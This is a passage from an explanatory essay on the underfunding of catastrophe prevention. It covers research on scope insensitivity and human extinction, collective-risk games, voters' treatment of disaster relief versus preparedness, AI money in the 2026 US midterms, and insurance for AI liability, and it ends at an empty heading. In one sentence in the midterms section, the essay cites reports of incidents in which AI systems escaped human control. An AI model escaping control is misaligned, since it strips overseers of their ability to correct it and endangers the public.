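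Slovic goes further and proposes that compassion can collapse as the number of victims grows. In a study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people could donate up to $5 to relieve hunger in Africa. They gave far more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. In an Israeli study by Kogut and Ritov, people gave more towards a $300,000 treatment when it would save one sick child than when it would save eight. But when they had to choose between helping one of the children and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven.

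This part of the argument has held up poorly. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, reports that Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment in 2024 and found no effect. In a study by other researchers, 1,835 Americans were no more willing to donate for one sick child than for eight. Slovic's claim that people struggle to feel the size of very large losses is still plausible, but there is now little reason to think that adding victims usually makes people less generous.

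### Human extinction and near-extinction

People can fully account for the number of deaths in an extinction and still miss much of what some philosophers think is at stake. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end humanity's future.

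In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Choosing the second meant that they found extinction "uniquely bad".

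The researchers also varied the story. Some participants read about zebras instead of humans, or about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children instead of killing them. Others read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. A final group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
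|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | | |
| Humans become sterile | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people respectively, divided among the versions. In the United States, the share in the sterilisation version did not differ significantly from the share in the basic one.

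The answer most people gave in the basic version is arithmetically sound if only people alive today count. With a world population of 8 billion, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and the larger one kills another 1.6 billion, so the first gap is four times as great. These people disagree with Parfit about whether the loss of future generations matters, and those who had not thought about that loss may have left it out. The reminder doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, but at least half of the participants still disagreed.

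Schubert and colleagues suggest that this attitude could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. It can explain only part of the shortfall, because Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more relies mainly on people alive today. Even a voter who gives no weight to the future has reason to pay for measures that save present lives cheaply. The attitude matters more for choosing between dangers, because it would lead people to treat a catastrophe humanity might recover from as almost equal to one it could not recover from.

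In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. On average, respondents thought funding work to prevent extinction was somewhat more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care.

### What people say about priorities

That last answer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63% agreed. But when another 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

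People saw extinction as a real possibility. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%. The median among 143 people in China was 15% for this century, although the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. Of the Americans asked, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

The Americans also said what share of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risk, and the median answer was 11%. Their median guess at what the world already spends was 2%, or roughly $2 trillion a year, which is far too high unless it includes most spending on clean energy. People may therefore overestimate how much governments spend on risks such as engineered pandemics. But the 11% is hard to take literally, because respondents did not have to say which taxes they would raise or which services they would cut, and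 the ranking suggests that they would protect health care and schools first.

Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Such high thresholds for an event that would kill everyone look like scope insensitivity.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers tried to make the scale of human extinction more vivid. All participants said how likely a risk of killing everyone in the world would have to be to become the top priority, but half first answered the same question about a city of 1 million people. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% among those asked about the city first and 20% among the rest. The city question did not significantly change how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five ordinary issues.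 On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it.

Another 568 Americans took part in a test of whether teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences would change their priorities. One group received 10 to 15 minutes of training, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most learned the method, but their priorities were the same as the untrained group's. The training did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%.

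A failure to grasp large numbers therefore cannot fully explain where people rank extinction. If it did, lowering the threshold should have raised its priority. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people may put relieving present suffering first. Their measure is also unstable. The untrained group in this last experiment averaged −0.68, compared with 0.54 in the city experiment, on the same scale and the same five issues. Small changes in the preceding questions may have moved the average across the neutral point.

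The researchers collected these answers between July 2022 and March 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. Estimates of the danger may have changed since then.

### Games with a shared loss

Survey respondents say what they would pay if everyone paid, whereas players in a *collective-risk game* must each decide what to pay without knowing what the others will do.

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008. Six players each start with €40 and play ten rounds. In each round, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which they know in advance. The researchers presented the game as a way of preventing climate change, and used the money from successful groups to pay for a newspaper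 advertisement about the issue.

A fair share is €20 each, or €2 a round. The two simplest outcomes leave each player with the following average amounts:

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives anything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

When the risk of loss was 90%, the players would all have been far better off reaching the target. Yet *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this version, reports that only about half of the groups did so. Success was rarer at the lower risks. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that total contributions were larger when the risk was high, but that most groups narrowly missed the target, so their players gave up nearly enough money to be safe and still faced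 the risk of loss.

When the risk of loss is 10%, a group that contributes nothing keeps €16 more per player on average than one that reaches the target. Protection costs more than the expected loss it prevents, so low contributions are not evidence of underfunding. At 50%, the two outcomes are equal on average, and only people who dislike risk or care about the advertisement have a reason to contribute. Only the 90% version clearly shows a group failing to buy protection that is worth its cost.

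A selfish player would gain by completing the fund for anything less than €36, because a player who keeps all €40 and faces a 90% chance of losing it has only €4 on average. That failure is therefore not simple free riding. No one can reach €120 alone, and contributions are wasted if the others hold back, so players must trust each other enough to start contributing and be patient enough to continue when somebody gives less than a fair share.

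*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen. This was true even when the players came from different cultures. Communication did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind.

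Unequal wealth can shift the burden onto the poorest. The later study of the 90% version also gave some groups starting sums between €20 and €60, and found that effort was divided unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* similarly found that poorer players contributed a disproportionate share.

### When nobody knows the target

Players in these games know exactly how much they need to contribute. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when they don't. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold, the amount needed to prevent the loss, undermined it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several experiments of this kind and finds that groups can coordinate well enough to stay on the safe side of a known threshold, but that coordination collapses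 and catastrophe is almost guaranteed when the threshold is uncertain.

A variation on Milinski's game shows why. Suppose that the other five players give €100 between them, and that missing the target brings a 90% chance of losing everything. In one version, the target is €120. In another, it could be anywhere from €60 to €180 with equal probability, and the players learn it only after they have paid. In the last, the target is again €120, but missing it destroys either 80% or 100% of each player's remaining money, with even chances. The sixth player can then expect to keep:

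| Sixth player gives | Known target | Unknown target | Known target, unknown loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €20.00 | €11.00 | €20.00 |
| €19 | €2.10 | €11.39 | €2.10 |
| Nothing | €4.00 | €16.00 | €4.00 |

As with countries that agree to limit pollution, breaking a promise is certain to cause the disaster only when the target is known. When it is unknown, keeping one euro raises everyone's chance of loss by only 0.75 percentage points, and the player who keeps it gains the whole euro but bears a sixth of the harm. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not affect the choice of a player who cares only about averages, because the average loss is the same.

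In the version with an unknown target, six players who all reason selfishly will sustain contributions of at most about €12 each, which leaves a 79% chance of loss. The group would do best if each player gave about €24, which would lower that chance to 28%. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, study the general case mathematically and find that the shape of the curve linking contributions to risk strongly affects whether groups can cooperate. Players can hold one another to the target more easily if risk drops abruptly at a known point. If it falls gradually, each player has an incentive to stop contributing early.

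AI resembles the version of the experiment with an unknown target. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people can no longer control it, or how much safety work would prevent that. A company that takes one more step without extra precautions probably adds only a little to the danger, so it can expect to gain from the step even if all companies would be better off stopping. Disagreement about where the danger begins may hurt an agreement more than disagreement about whether a disaster would kill millions or billions.

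Research that locates the danger point could therefore make an agreement to stop before it easier to keep, as well as helping developers know when to be careful. But the estimate would have to be precise. In the example, selfish players will give enough to be completely safe only if they know the target to within about €8, or 7%, on either side. Estimates of dangerous AI capabilities are nowhere near that accurate. There may not be a single threshold, because the danger also depends on each developer's safeguards and on who uses the system.

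The same review of threshold experiments reports that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. Warnings about a possible point of no return may therefore still encourage some cooperation, even if they are too vague to support a firm agreement.

### From individual choices to budgets

These experiments show how individuals, mostly students, shoppers and members of online panels, respond to particular questions and incentives. The surveys usually asked about imaginary payments, and the games put tens of euros at stake. People might take more care if their lives or savings were in danger, but real decisions about catastrophes lack the quick feedback that helps players learn.

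Governments can avoid their citizens' difficulty with large numbers by assigning a fixed value to each statistical life. An American agency that uses $10 million counts 100,000 expected deaths as ten times as bad as 10,000, regardless of how its officials feel. Scope insensitivity can still affect the budget if politicians reject the agency's advice or never ask for it, but a survey of shoppers can't measure how often that happens.

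The games also leave out much of what governments can do, such as negotiating for years, inspecting one another and punishing countries that break an agreement. Countries are less equal than Milinski's players, none of whom could afford to protect the group alone. A large country can sometimes pay for protection alone, as with asteroid deflection, so the games are more relevant to dangers that require many countries to contribute or show restraint.

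The players also bear the whole loss, whereas most of the harm from an AI company's mistake would fall on outsiders. A game modelling AI companies would need to let players risk other people's money. Milinski's results may therefore understate how readily companies would take such a risk, unless regulation, legal liability or concern for their reputation restrained them.

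## Evidence from elections and public budgets

Governments provide most protection against disasters, and the politicians who set government budgets have to win elections. As Posner noted, politicians discount disasters that will probably strike after they leave office. They may also get little credit for preventing one that would have struck while they were in office.

Suppose a governor pays for a levee. If no flood comes before the next election, voters will have seen only the cost. If a flood comes and the levee holds, nobody can see the damage it prevented. A governor who builds nothing will probably face no political consequences. If a flood does come, that governor can send money to people whose homes it damaged, and they will know exactly what they received.

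### How American counties voted

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters reward disaster relief and preparedness differently. It used data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in over 3,000 American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, emergency planning and training for firefighters. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

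Their main estimates imply the following effects on the vote share of the president's party when spending in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person over three years. The ranges come from the published standard errors.

| Type of spending | Change in vote share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | +0.77 points | +0.33 to +1.22 |
| Preparedness | −0.23 points | −0.58 to +0.12 |

Relief won votes at a price of about $27,000 each. Preparedness had no detectable effect.

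Counties that receive a lot of relief may differ from others in ways that also affect how they vote. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself in other elections and removed national swings in each year. They also controlled for disaster damage and for the county's previous vote. The last control matters because presidents sent a county 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of past support. The results hardly changed when they added controls for income and race or for spending in neighbouring counties. But nobody assigned the relief at random, so part of the effect could still have come from presidents sending more of it to counties that were already moving towards their party.

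The evidence that voters reward relief is stronger than the evidence that they ignore preparedness. Preparedness budgets were so small that even a large effect per dollar would be hard to detect. If preparedness won votes at the same rate as relief, one per $27,000, spending an extra $1 per person nationwide (about $291 million) would win some 11,000 votes, or 0.01% of the total. With its margin of error, the study's estimate for that much extra preparedness ranges from a loss of 0.17 percentage points to a gain of 0.03, which includes 0.01. The data can't rule out that a dollar of preparedness wins as many votes as a dollar of relief.

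### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra also compared damage in each county with earlier preparedness spending. A 1% increase in this spending over two four-year election cycles lowered damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. This is a measured value for *a* in Parson's formula, a number analysts have to guess for most catastrophes.

Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction saved $49.4 million. The extra preparedness cost $6.7 million, so each dollar spent saved $7.37 in one cycle. The protection lasts into later cycles but declines by about 6% a year, and Healy and Malhotra discounted future savings at 4% a year. Adding up the savings over all later cycles gives about $15 per dollar spent.

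This estimate is uncertain, and its statistical margin of error alone runs from about $3 to $27. Healy and Malhotra also measured spending as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one. For a county that spends $1 per person, a 1% increase in spending raises the amount inside the logarithm by only half a percent, so treating the two percentages as equal may overstate the savings. They add that governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the average one. But even if the true figure were a fifth of the estimate, each dollar would save $3, which meets the test for underfunding. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a similar US Chamber of Commerce figure of $13 saved per dollar.

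Spending moved in the wrong direction between the 1988 and 2004 election cycles, with relief rising from $5 to $68 per person and preparedness falling from $1.41 to $0.53. If grants to fire departments are included, most of which were to prepare for terrorism, preparedness spending instead rose to $3.55, still far less than relief.

### Is the problem a short horizon?

The study gives little support to the idea that voters notice only what happens just before an election, despite the word "myopic" in its title. Relief in the final year had about the same effect as relief over three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved credit probably does not explain the lack of reward. Larger projects, which should be easier to notice, did not win votes either.

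The type of benefit mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that went to the community, such as debris removal. Almost all preparedness spending is for the community, so part of what looks like political short-sightedness may be another consequence of public goods, since people are more grateful for a cheque than for protection they share with everyone. Healy and Malhotra could not test whether direct payments for preparedness would win votes, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

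Support for prevention can rise sharply after a disaster elsewhere. Engineers called the poor state of the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, and Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted for it, although most of the money went to other parts of the state.

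Such support may fade before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, three years after Katrina.

### Voters who know about prevention

Vote totals show what voters reward, but they don't measure what voters want. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults. When they had to choose, 69% gave priority to disaster prevention and 20% to relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

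Respondents then rated hypothetical governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

Voters in the survey knew exactly what the governor had done, which real voters seldom do. Gilens and colleagues think this lack of information may explain why prevention earned no votes in the county data. Their survey supports this explanation, but imaginary taxes are easier to accept than real ones. They also looked at referendums, where voters know what they are paying for. They found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990.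 Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on any subject. The difference means little with only 11 cases, but the high approval rate counts against the idea that voters dislike paying for prevention.

Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another experiment, in which Americans divided $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People who received no information gave about half to preparedness, and people who learned how much damage preparedness can prevent gave more.

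Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, studied this in southern Malawi, which floods almost every year. Participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament. Hartmann randomly varied whether each candidate had tried to prevent flood damage or provide relief, and whether those efforts had succeeded. Participants rewarded attempts at relief more than attempts at prevention, but valued successful prevention about as much as successful relief. They also became more willing to reward attempts at prevention after seeing several succeed.

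Such learning is possible with yearly floods, but nobody can watch repeated attempts to prevent human extinction. Hartmann also discusses a model by Gailmard and Patty in which voters reasonably distrust prevention. Politicians know more than voters about whether a project is necessary, and corrupt ones can profit from unnecessary work, so spending on prevention can signal corruption. Gilens and colleagues found that Americans did not consider the risk of waste a very good reason to prefer relief.

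Evidence from other countries mostly supports the finding that relief wins votes. After the Elbe flooded parts of Germany in 2002, the governing party gained about 7 percentage points in the affected areas. Hartmann reports a Brazilian study in which voters rewarded both relief and preparedness after a drought, though relief had a larger and more consistent effect.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the American public is equally interested in preparedness and relief. State legislators, however, tend to think voters care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise prevention, so voters hear less about it and have less opportunity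 to reward it.

### Pandemic budgets before and after Covid-19

American spending on pandemic preparedness has risen after emergencies and then declined. After the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress greatly increased emergency-preparedness grants to health departments and hospitals. Grants to health departments then fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, and grants to hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020, before allowing for inflation. Congress also provided short-term emergency funding for particular outbreaks, such as $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. In 2016, an international commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine recommended that the world spend an extra $4.5 billion a year preparing for pandemics.

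Covid-19 showed how much more governments will spend once a disaster has begun. The United States provided about $4.6 trillion for its response, mostly to support households, businesses and local governments. This was about 1,000 times the annual cost of the commission's worldwide proposal.

Prevention received far less, even during the pandemic. The Biden administration proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in 2021 and an $88 billion five-year plan in 2022, but Congress funded neither. The larger plan would have cost about 0.5% of the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States.

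International funding also fell short. In 2021, a panel advising the G20 group of large economies called for at least $15 billion a year in additional international money for pandemic preparedness. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund the following year, and its first three rounds of grants, through 2025, totaled about $1.2 billion. This is less than a tenth of what the panel wanted in a single year, although countries also fund preparedness through other channels.

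American support declined further in 2025. The Trump administration proposed ending the hospital grants, cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, and closed the US Agency for International Development, which had helped poorer countries detect outbreaks. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. The organisation had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

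The neglect before 2020 fits the theory that politicians avoid spending on disasters that probably won't happen before the next election. The cuts after 2020 are harder to explain this way, because voters had just lived through a pandemic and another could have come at any time. Distrust of health agencies and vaccines also played a part.

Voters did not demand the cuts. In the 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, most Trump voters, Republicans and people who distrusted government agreed that the government should have spent more before Covid-19 to prepare for such a pandemic. When the researchers repeated part of the survey in 2023, average support for more spending on disaster prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but people still prioritised prevention over relief. Voters who favour prevention in a survey can still choose candidates for other reasons, which leaves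 politicians free to cut it.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The US congressional elections of November 2026 tested whether voters would respond to a danger that has not yet caused a catastrophe. Much of the campaign money came through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The AI industry's main network, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from investors and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). This made the industry seem likely to dominate, but *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI staff.

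*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring AI regulation had spent $44.4 million on the elections by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million by those aligned with the industry. These figures count money spent independently for or against candidates. They exclude safety research and do not cover all lobbying.

A few donors can pay for a political campaign even though everyone shares the benefits of better regulation. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports AI safety rules. Anthropic may also have a commercial interest in the rules its competitors face, so its donation may not be purely a contribution to a public good. One donor told Curi that he gave because he feared industry money would silence politicians.

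The side favouring regulation did well. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed ten candidates between them, all of whom lost.

But nine of the ten losing targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. Public First's network supported candidates from both parties, which helps to separate the effect of AI from the effect of party. Of the supported candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better. The tenth losing target, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat, so the national swing cannot explain his defeat, but one race is very little evidence.

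In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But larger shares named other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, interpreted the election result as a rejection of President Trump in *Another Repudiation Election* (2026).

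The poll question also combined two different concerns. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. A data centre can raise electricity bills and use local water, and residents can see it. This opposition therefore fits the finding that voters respond to effects they experience directly, but it is weak evidence of how much they would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe.

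Some candidates did campaign on that danger. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described it as an existential crisis. He beat his Republican opponent, which shows at least that a candidate in a competitive state could take this position without an obvious penalty.

Hashim and Irwin attribute much of the backlash against the industry to incidents in the preceding months in which AI systems escaped human control. Voters may therefore have been reacting to events they had already seen, as Californians did after Katrina, as well as to forecasts.

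The election could still increase protection by changing what politicians believe. Sean Spicer, a former White House press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should turn Trump's AI accord into law before 2028. If legislators underestimate support for prevention, an electoral defeat may correct their estimate faster than a survey would, even if AI did not cause the defeat.

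### When the danger is only a few years away

There is less reason to expect politicians to neglect a disaster that could happen before they leave office. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening within a century, spread evenly. Only 0.6 percentage points of that risk fall within a new senator's six-year term. If the disaster instead has a 10% chance of happening within the next six years, the entire risk falls within that term.

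Some people in the AI industry expect major changes within that time. Hashim and Irwin quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks AI systems may be able to improve themselves without human help in 2027. Representatives elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2029. Clark's forecast is not of a disaster, but anyone who thinks this ability would be dangerous has reason to want protection during the current Congress.

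Short timelines change political incentives only if politicians or voters believe them. Americans' earlier median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction within a century does not suggest that they expected it soon. The midterm exit polls had no question about when voters expected an AI disaster, so they cannot show whether those expectations have changed.

Even politicians who expect the danger soon may get little credit for preventing it. If a safety rule works, voters will see slower or more expensive AI products and no catastrophe, and opponents can argue that the danger was never real. Healy and Malhotra found no electoral reward even for preparedness projects completed within a single term. Voters also couldn't punish politicians for allowing an AI system to kill everyone, because no voters would survive.

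A closer danger also leaves less time to prepare. A government that expects trouble in 20 years can put off acting until after the next two elections, but one that expects it in two years may have only one budget to act. Politicians would then have to fund protection before voters had seen any evidence that it works.

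## Evidence from insurance markets

Insurance can make a company pay for a danger before any disaster happens. An insurer charges a yearly premium and can lower it when a customer becomes safer, so the customer has a reason to take precautions whatever voters or politicians think. This works for fires and car crashes, but insurers sell little cover against the largest disasters.

### How insurance rewards prevention

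Suppose a factory has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would do $50 million of damage. Sprinklers would cost $100,000 a year and halve that chance, cutting the expected annual loss by $250,000. An insurer that inspects the factory can take $250,000 off the annual premium once the sprinklers work, leaving the owner $150,000 better off. If the insurer never checks and charges everyone the same, a fully insured owner gains nothing by installing them. Economists call it *moral hazard* when people take less care because someone else will bear the loss.

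Besides adjusting premiums, insurers limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, refusing cover to anyone who lacks certain precautions, inspecting premises, and rejecting claims from customers who broke the terms. They also pay for prevention. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how fire insurers in 18th-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, which is worth little to its owner but a lot to a company that insures the whole street.

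American insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and in 1959 set up an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* credits that institute with contributing to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile driven over the 20th century. Better roads, medicine and government rules also helped, so nobody can say how much of the fall insurers caused.

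### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers prefer risks with a known probability, a clear and measurable loss, and many customers who are unlikely to claim at the same time. The premium also has to be affordable.

The independence of customers' losses matters most when insuring against catastrophes. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses worth $200,000 each, and each has an independent 1% chance of burning down in a year. About 100 will burn, costing $20 million, and in almost every year the number will be between 70 and 130. Premiums of $26 million a year would nearly always be enough. Now suppose the danger is an earthquake with a 1% yearly chance of destroying all the houses together. The average loss is still $20 million a year, but the earthquake would cost the insurer $2 billion, or 77 years of premiums.

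The insurance industry depends on losses not coinciding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a longer paper by Trout, puts the surplus behind American property and liability insurance at about $1.1 trillion and roughly estimates the total cover at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. That cover is about 30 to 40 times the surplus. The largest single policies are in the low billions of dollars, and Trout thinks a company can get at most about $20 billion of cover by combining policies. These limits reflect the industry's *insurance capacity*, the largest loss that insurers and their backers are able and willing to cover.

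*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that many businesses rely on AI models from a few companies, so one fault could produce insurance claims from all of those businesses at once.

Insurers can often put a usable price on a poorly understood danger, even with little data, if they know they are covering it. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. Trout reports that this was roughly right, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, also coped fairly well with Covid-19, but property insurers lost heavily because they had not noticed that their policies exposed them to a pandemic.

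Insurers may stop covering a risk after a large loss. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited their terrorism cover or left the market. The US government later agreed to share the cost of future attacks. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that the government pays most of the loss above a threshold and can recover some or all of its money through surcharges on later premiums. Insurers still lose enough of their own money to care about the risk.

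Investors can also provide capacity by buying *catastrophe bonds*, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses using such bonds for AI. These bonds could raise the limit well above what insurers can pay alone, provided financial markets still work after the disaster.

Extinction is uninsurable however much capital insurers hold, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. An insurer could sell a policy against extinction at any price and never have to pay out, so it would have no reason to inspect the customer or reward safety.

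### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company is *judgment-proof* when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could do, which leaves it too little reason to prevent that harm. For example, if a company worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, bankruptcy would limit its loss to $50 billion, so it has a financial reason to consider at most 5% of the damage when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

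A precaution that halves the chance of the accident saves society $5 billion a year on average. It saves the company only $250 million, so the company will reject it if it costs more than that. The company has even less reason to limit the damage. Cutting the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion is worth $9 billion a year to society and nothing to the company's owners, who lose everything in either case. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about an AI accident that kills a million people, and proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victims' losses. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that the company can afford to pay for but that could easily have been much worse.

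Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. The insurer charges for the expected harm in advance, and the company can reduce that charge by becoming safer. For the company in the example, the effect depends on how much cover it can buy:

| Insurance cover | Share of the $1 trillion loss that company and insurer bear | Yearly saving to the company from halving the chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $250 million |
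| $2 billion | 5.2% | $260 million |
| $20 billion | 7% | $350 million |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $5 billion |

The savings assume that premiums equal expected claims and that the insurer can observe the precaution. Insuring the full loss would fully correct the company's incentive, but would use up nearly all the surplus of American property and liability insurers. Even with the most cover Trout thinks any company can buy, 93% of the loss would have no effect on the company's costs.

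Trout's paper cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take too little care. One of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The prospect of bankruptcy can also lead a company to take more care, because it may spend more freely on safety when its creditors would otherwise take the money after an accident. This effect matters little when an accident is unlikely.

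How far the problem applies to AI depends on the company and the size of the disaster. In mid-2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each easily pay $20 billion in damages, while most AI start-ups would probably go bankrupt. The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic was less clear because they might be able to raise the money from investors. Much of a start-up's value lies in its software and staff, and staff can leave. The leading start-ups have grown since, which raises the limit on what they could pay, but a company worth $1 trillion would still bear only about 6% of a loss as large as the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States.

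### How the United States insures nuclear reactors

Nuclear liability insurance is the best-known attempt to insure a technology whose worst accident could bankrupt its operator. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the American system, which now has two layers of coverage.

Reactor operators buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, whoever caused it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the maximum contribution at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in all. With the private insurance, the total is $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion if a possible 5% surcharge is added to the contributions.

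The Act caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress would have to provide any further compensation. An operator with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a strong reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

Two organizations provide much of the insurance for nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture of insurance companies, sells the liability cover. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, covers damage to the operators' own plants.

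### Did the nuclear scheme improve safety or subsidise risk?

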